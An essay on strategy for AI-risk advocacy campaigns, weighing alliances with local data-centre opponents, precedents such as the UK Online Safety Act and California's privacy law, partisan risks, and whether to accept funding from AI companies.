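Groups that oppose data centres have already turned supporters into activists, which AI-risk campaigns find difficult. Their members go to council meetings, collect signatures and know their local politicians. If each of the 843 groups had 20 active members, an invented but modest figure, they would have about 17,000 in total. If one in ten of those members also wrote to Congress about dangerous AI, Congress would receive about 1,700 letters from people an AI-risk campaign did not have to find through advertising.

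The message tests described earlier also suggest that near-term harms attract more people than extinction does. Someone who joins over an electricity bill may then hear about other dangers from people they trust. But Annenberg's surveys give reason to doubt that opposition to data centres will lead to support for restricting AI. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in four months, while the share of Americans who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at about 68%. Heavy users of AI were also almost as likely to oppose a local data centre as people who never use it.

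That matters less if most people already want more regulation, but nobody has tested how many data-centre activists would act on AI safety if asked.

Supporters of an alliance also argue that a law about one harm can later expand to cover others. They often cite two cases, one British and one Californian.

### Molly Russell and the Online Safety Act

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, killed herself in November 2017. Her family found that she had been seeing a lot of material about suicide and self-harm on Instagram and other sites. In January 2019 her father, Ian Russell, told the BBC that Instagram had helped kill her. Within weeks, Instagram promised to ban graphic images of self-harm.

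That April, the government proposed a legal duty for online platforms to protect their users, with a regulator to enforce it. It introduced a bill in March 2022. In September 2022, a coroner concluded that the negative effects of online content had contributed to Molly's death. This finding moved the argument from what she had looked at to what the platforms had shown her. The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, almost six years after she died.

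The Act makes platforms reduce the risk of illegal content and protect children from harmful material. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine platforms up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. Ministers can add to the list of priority offences and Ofcom can revise its codes of practice, both without a new act of Parliament. In 2026 the government moved to bring more AI chatbots under the law, after people used the chatbot Grok to make fake sexual images of real people. The government kept the Act even though more than half a million people had signed a petition to repeal it.

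The government had published an internet safety strategy the month before Molly died, so her death did not start this process, but her father's campaign probably made the law stronger and harder to abandon. In November 2022, before the bill was expanded, ministers dropped its duties on content that was legal but harmful to adults.

### California's privacy law

Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer in San Francisco, started worrying about privacy after a Google engineer told him how much the company knew about people. He spent about $3 million on a ballot initiative that would let Californians find out what data companies held about them and stop companies from selling it.

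In March 2018, newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. By May, Mactaggart's campaign had submitted more than 600,000 signatures, far more than it needed. Technology companies now had good reason to prefer an ordinary law, because California's legislature can't easily change a law that voters have passed.

Mactaggart agreed to withdraw his initiative if legislators passed an acceptable bill by 28 June, his deadline for withdrawing it. They rushed the California Consumer Privacy Act through in about a week, and the governor signed it on the 28th. The act gave consumers less power to sue than the initiative would have, but in 2020 voters approved a second Mactaggart initiative that strengthened the law and created a state privacy agency. About 20 states now have broad privacy laws, though most followed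 a milder model that Virginia adopted in 2021.

Mactaggart's money achieved a lot because he never had to win the first vote; companies and legislators only had to believe that he would. The campaigners' claim about cheap, popular causes predicts this result, and the 40 wins in November could make a similar threat believable elsewhere.

### Do these laws show that concern about one harm can control another?

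Both laws expanded but stayed close to their original subjects. The Online Safety Act came to cover chatbots because they can harm the same users in similar ways, but it doesn't limit how powerful a model companies may train. California's second privacy law mostly strengthened the first.

Russell and Mactaggart also wanted roughly the laws they got on children's safety and privacy, whereas an AI-risk campaigner who supported a data-centre ban mainly to prevent extinction would be using it as a route to something else. The cases are therefore good evidence that a popular law can survive and become stronger, but weak evidence that a law about electricity bills will lead to a treaty on superintelligence.

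They were also chosen in hindsight because they succeeded. Outrage at an obvious harm often achieves much less. After a gunman killed 20 children at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, Congress passed no major gun law for almost a decade.

Both laws had an institution that could act later, Ofcom in Britain and eventually the privacy agency in California. A child-safety law that let a regulator test AI models before release could one day cover other dangers, whereas a law that only set a minimum age for using chatbots would need new legislation to do so. AI-risk campaigners who join a fight over children or jobs should care at least as much about the powers a law creates as about the harm it names.

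### Would blocking data centres make AI safer?

Data-centre laws could affect the most powerful models more directly than child-safety laws, because training those models takes enormous computing power. One site under construction in Texas, Nexus Hubbard, would use 6,400 megawatts, 256 times the limit that Sunbury voted for. Companies can avoid Sunbury more easily than they can avoid whole states. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned US capacity.

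But the conditions for ending these restrictions have little to do with dangerous AI. Gina Hinojosa, who won the race for governor of Texas, campaigned for a moratorium that would last until the state passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Once those laws passed, companies could resume building even if nobody had learned to control the models that would run there. They could also use the delay to build in other countries.

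An AI-risk campaigner may still think the delay is worthwhile. But it would be a mistake to count the measure that causes it as a safety law, or to spend years winning rules on noise and water in the hope that legislators will later add rules on superintelligence.

### Is it honest to use someone else's concern?

A campaigner who thinks fears about AI's water use are exaggerated should not hand out leaflets repeating those fears. That would be dishonest even if it worked, and activists who oppose data centres would have good reason to feel used if they found out.

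Allies can keep their own reasons for opposing AI. A farmer who opposes a data centre because of its water use and an AI researcher who opposes it because of what it will train can each explain their reasons at the same meeting. PauseAI and Pull the Plug did something similar when they shared a march in London. The signers of the superintelligence statement, from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, agreed on a demand without agreeing on much else.

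Some local groups may not want speakers at their meetings who openly warn about human extinction. Some AI-risk supporters are also reluctant to join forces. One reader who commented on an article in Transformer objected that losing control of AI is a different problem from losing jobs, and that a campaign about extinction has no reason to focus on the unemployed. The problems are different, but people worried about either one can still want the same law. Independent testing of AI models, for example, could look for both dangerous capabilities and harm to children.

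### What if the companies fix the problem?

An electricity company can cut bills and a data center developer can use less water. If local opponents then drop their opposition, AI-risk campaigners will lose these allies without getting any closer to a pause.

Gallup asked opponents of data centres to explain in their own words why they were opposed. Half mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. About one in five mentioned the local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher bills. Far fewer mentioned concerns about AI itself. So most of these opponents would have no obvious reason to keep campaigning against AI if companies built their data centres somewhere else.

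The variety of complaints makes opponents harder to satisfy, though, because a developer that pays for its own power still hasn't dealt with traffic or noise. Even among people who told Gallup they were not worried about the environment, 52% opposed a local data centre. Job loss could remain a political issue for even longer, since a company can't fix it by moving a data centre.

An alliance can also be useful even if it doesn't last. In California, the threat of the initiative had to last only until legislators passed the bill. An AI-risk campaign should therefore ask its allies for help with a particular vote, rather than assume they will also help with the next one.

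### Could AI become one party's cause?

Campaigners fear that AI will become a partisan issue, as climate change did. In the late 1990s, Gallup found that about half of both Democrats and Republicans thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about two-fifths of Republicans. That year the Republican candidate for president, John McCain, still supported limits on emissions. When a bill to set such limits passed the House in 2009, only eight Republicans voted for it.

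The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula examined decades of news coverage and found signs that hearing Democratic politicians support climate action made Republicans more sceptical about climate change. The usual explanation for this scepticism is that fossil-fuel companies and conservative groups taught Republicans to doubt the science. If Democratic support did have this effect, an issue can lose one party's voters simply because the other party's leaders are its most visible supporters.

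On AI, Republicans still lean the same way as Democrats, but less strongly:

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centres in their area (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 69% | 54% | 15 points |
| Strongly oppose a local AI data centre (Gallup) | 56% | 39% | 17 points |
| Think the government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 80% | 58% | 22 points |
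| Think AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

Party leaders have begun to take sides. Donald Trump said that communities opposing data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor" (Uko, 2026, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*). Democrats who had called for a halt to construction won the governorships of Texas, Georgia and Maine (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). After the election, Greg Casar, the Democrat who wrote the superintelligence bill with Bernie Sanders, called the revolt against data centres "the early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake".

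Local fights have stayed more bipartisan. Greg Abbott, the Republican whom Hinojosa beat in Texas, had already told regulators to stop issuing data-centre permits. Conserve Ohio, which organised many of Ohio's measures, describes itself as bipartisan, and several of its measures won more than 70% of the vote. In a town split evenly between the parties, a measure needs at least 40% of Republicans to reach 70%, even if every Democrat votes for it. It probably helps that ballot measures carry no party label.

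AI-risk campaigns endanger themselves more by adopting all of the left's demands than by working with people on the left. In These Times' *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms* (2026), by two progressive organisers, combines AI safety with a jobs guarantee, a tax on AI companies and opposition to surveillance technology in immigration enforcement. Each demand might bring in some supporters, but a Republican who wants safer AI would have to accept the other demands to join. Another of Transformer's readers warned against letting AI safety become part of a left-wing "omnicause" and argued that populist conservatives have their own reasons to fear mass unemployment and extinction.

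Campaigners can reduce this risk, but not remove it, by making a separate alliance for each demand and getting a Republican and a Democrat to co-sponsor a bill. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, so a campaign that waits for equal support from both parties could miss its best chance to pass a law. But a law that only one party supports is easier to repeal after the next election, and an international treaty would need to outlast several presidents.

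### Should campaigns accept help from AI companies?

Some campaigners would rather work with AI companies than with people who live near the companies' facilities. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit side of the Public First network. The argument for taking such money is that the other side has so much of it. Baumgartner and colleagues found that rich groups in Washington usually face other rich groups. A campaign without rich allies may not be able to keep lobbying for the years that most laws take. A company that builds AI can also tell legislators that a safety rule is workable, and they may not believe a protester who says the same.

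The donor could end up deciding what the campaign asks for. Anthropic wants safeguards but opposes a general pause, and so far Public First has not asked for one. The money may not have changed anyone's mind, since Public First's founders may never have wanted a pause and Anthropic may have chosen them for that reason. Either way, groups in the movement that ask for what a company can accept will have more staff and advertising than groups that don't.

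Some campaigners have little trust in Anthropic as a donor, as the Center for AI Safety's November statement calling it "not a safe AI company" shows. If the signers are right, a campaign that takes Anthropic's money helps the company look responsible while it races to build the self-improving AI it warns about. Anthropic's defenders can reply that its rivals would build the same systems anyway, and that attacking the company most willing to support regulation discourages the others from supporting it.

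Economists call coalitions like this "bootleggers and Baptists." In 1983 Bruce Yandle described how both groups supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists because they disapproved of drinking and the bootleggers because the bans removed their legal competitors. The bootleggers profited from a law that the Baptists made respectable. David Sacks makes a similar accusation against AI companies when he complains about regulatory capture, and it will sound more convincing if a company is paying the campaigners who demand regulation.

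Tobacco is a closer comparison. In the 2000s, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids worked for a law that would let the US Food and Drug Administration regulate cigarettes, and Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company, supported it too. Rival companies called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because its limits on advertising would make it harder for them to catch up. Some anti-smoking campaigners thought the deal was a betrayal. The law passed in 2009 and gave the agency real powers over ingredients and marketing, but prevented it from banning cigarettes altogether. A campaign for AI safeguards might consider an equivalent law a great success, but a campaign for a pause could be worse off with a regulator that can't order one than with a few more years without a law.

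Taking money from AI companies would also make it harder for a campaign to work with opponents of data centres. Nexus Hubbard, the 6,400-megawatt site in Texas, is mostly for Anthropic's use. A group that took Anthropic's money would have trouble explaining this to the site's neighbours, who might reasonably ask whether it would still help them if Anthropic objected. A campaign can avoid most of this problem by supporting company proposals it agrees with, such as a mandatory waiting period, without taking the company's money.
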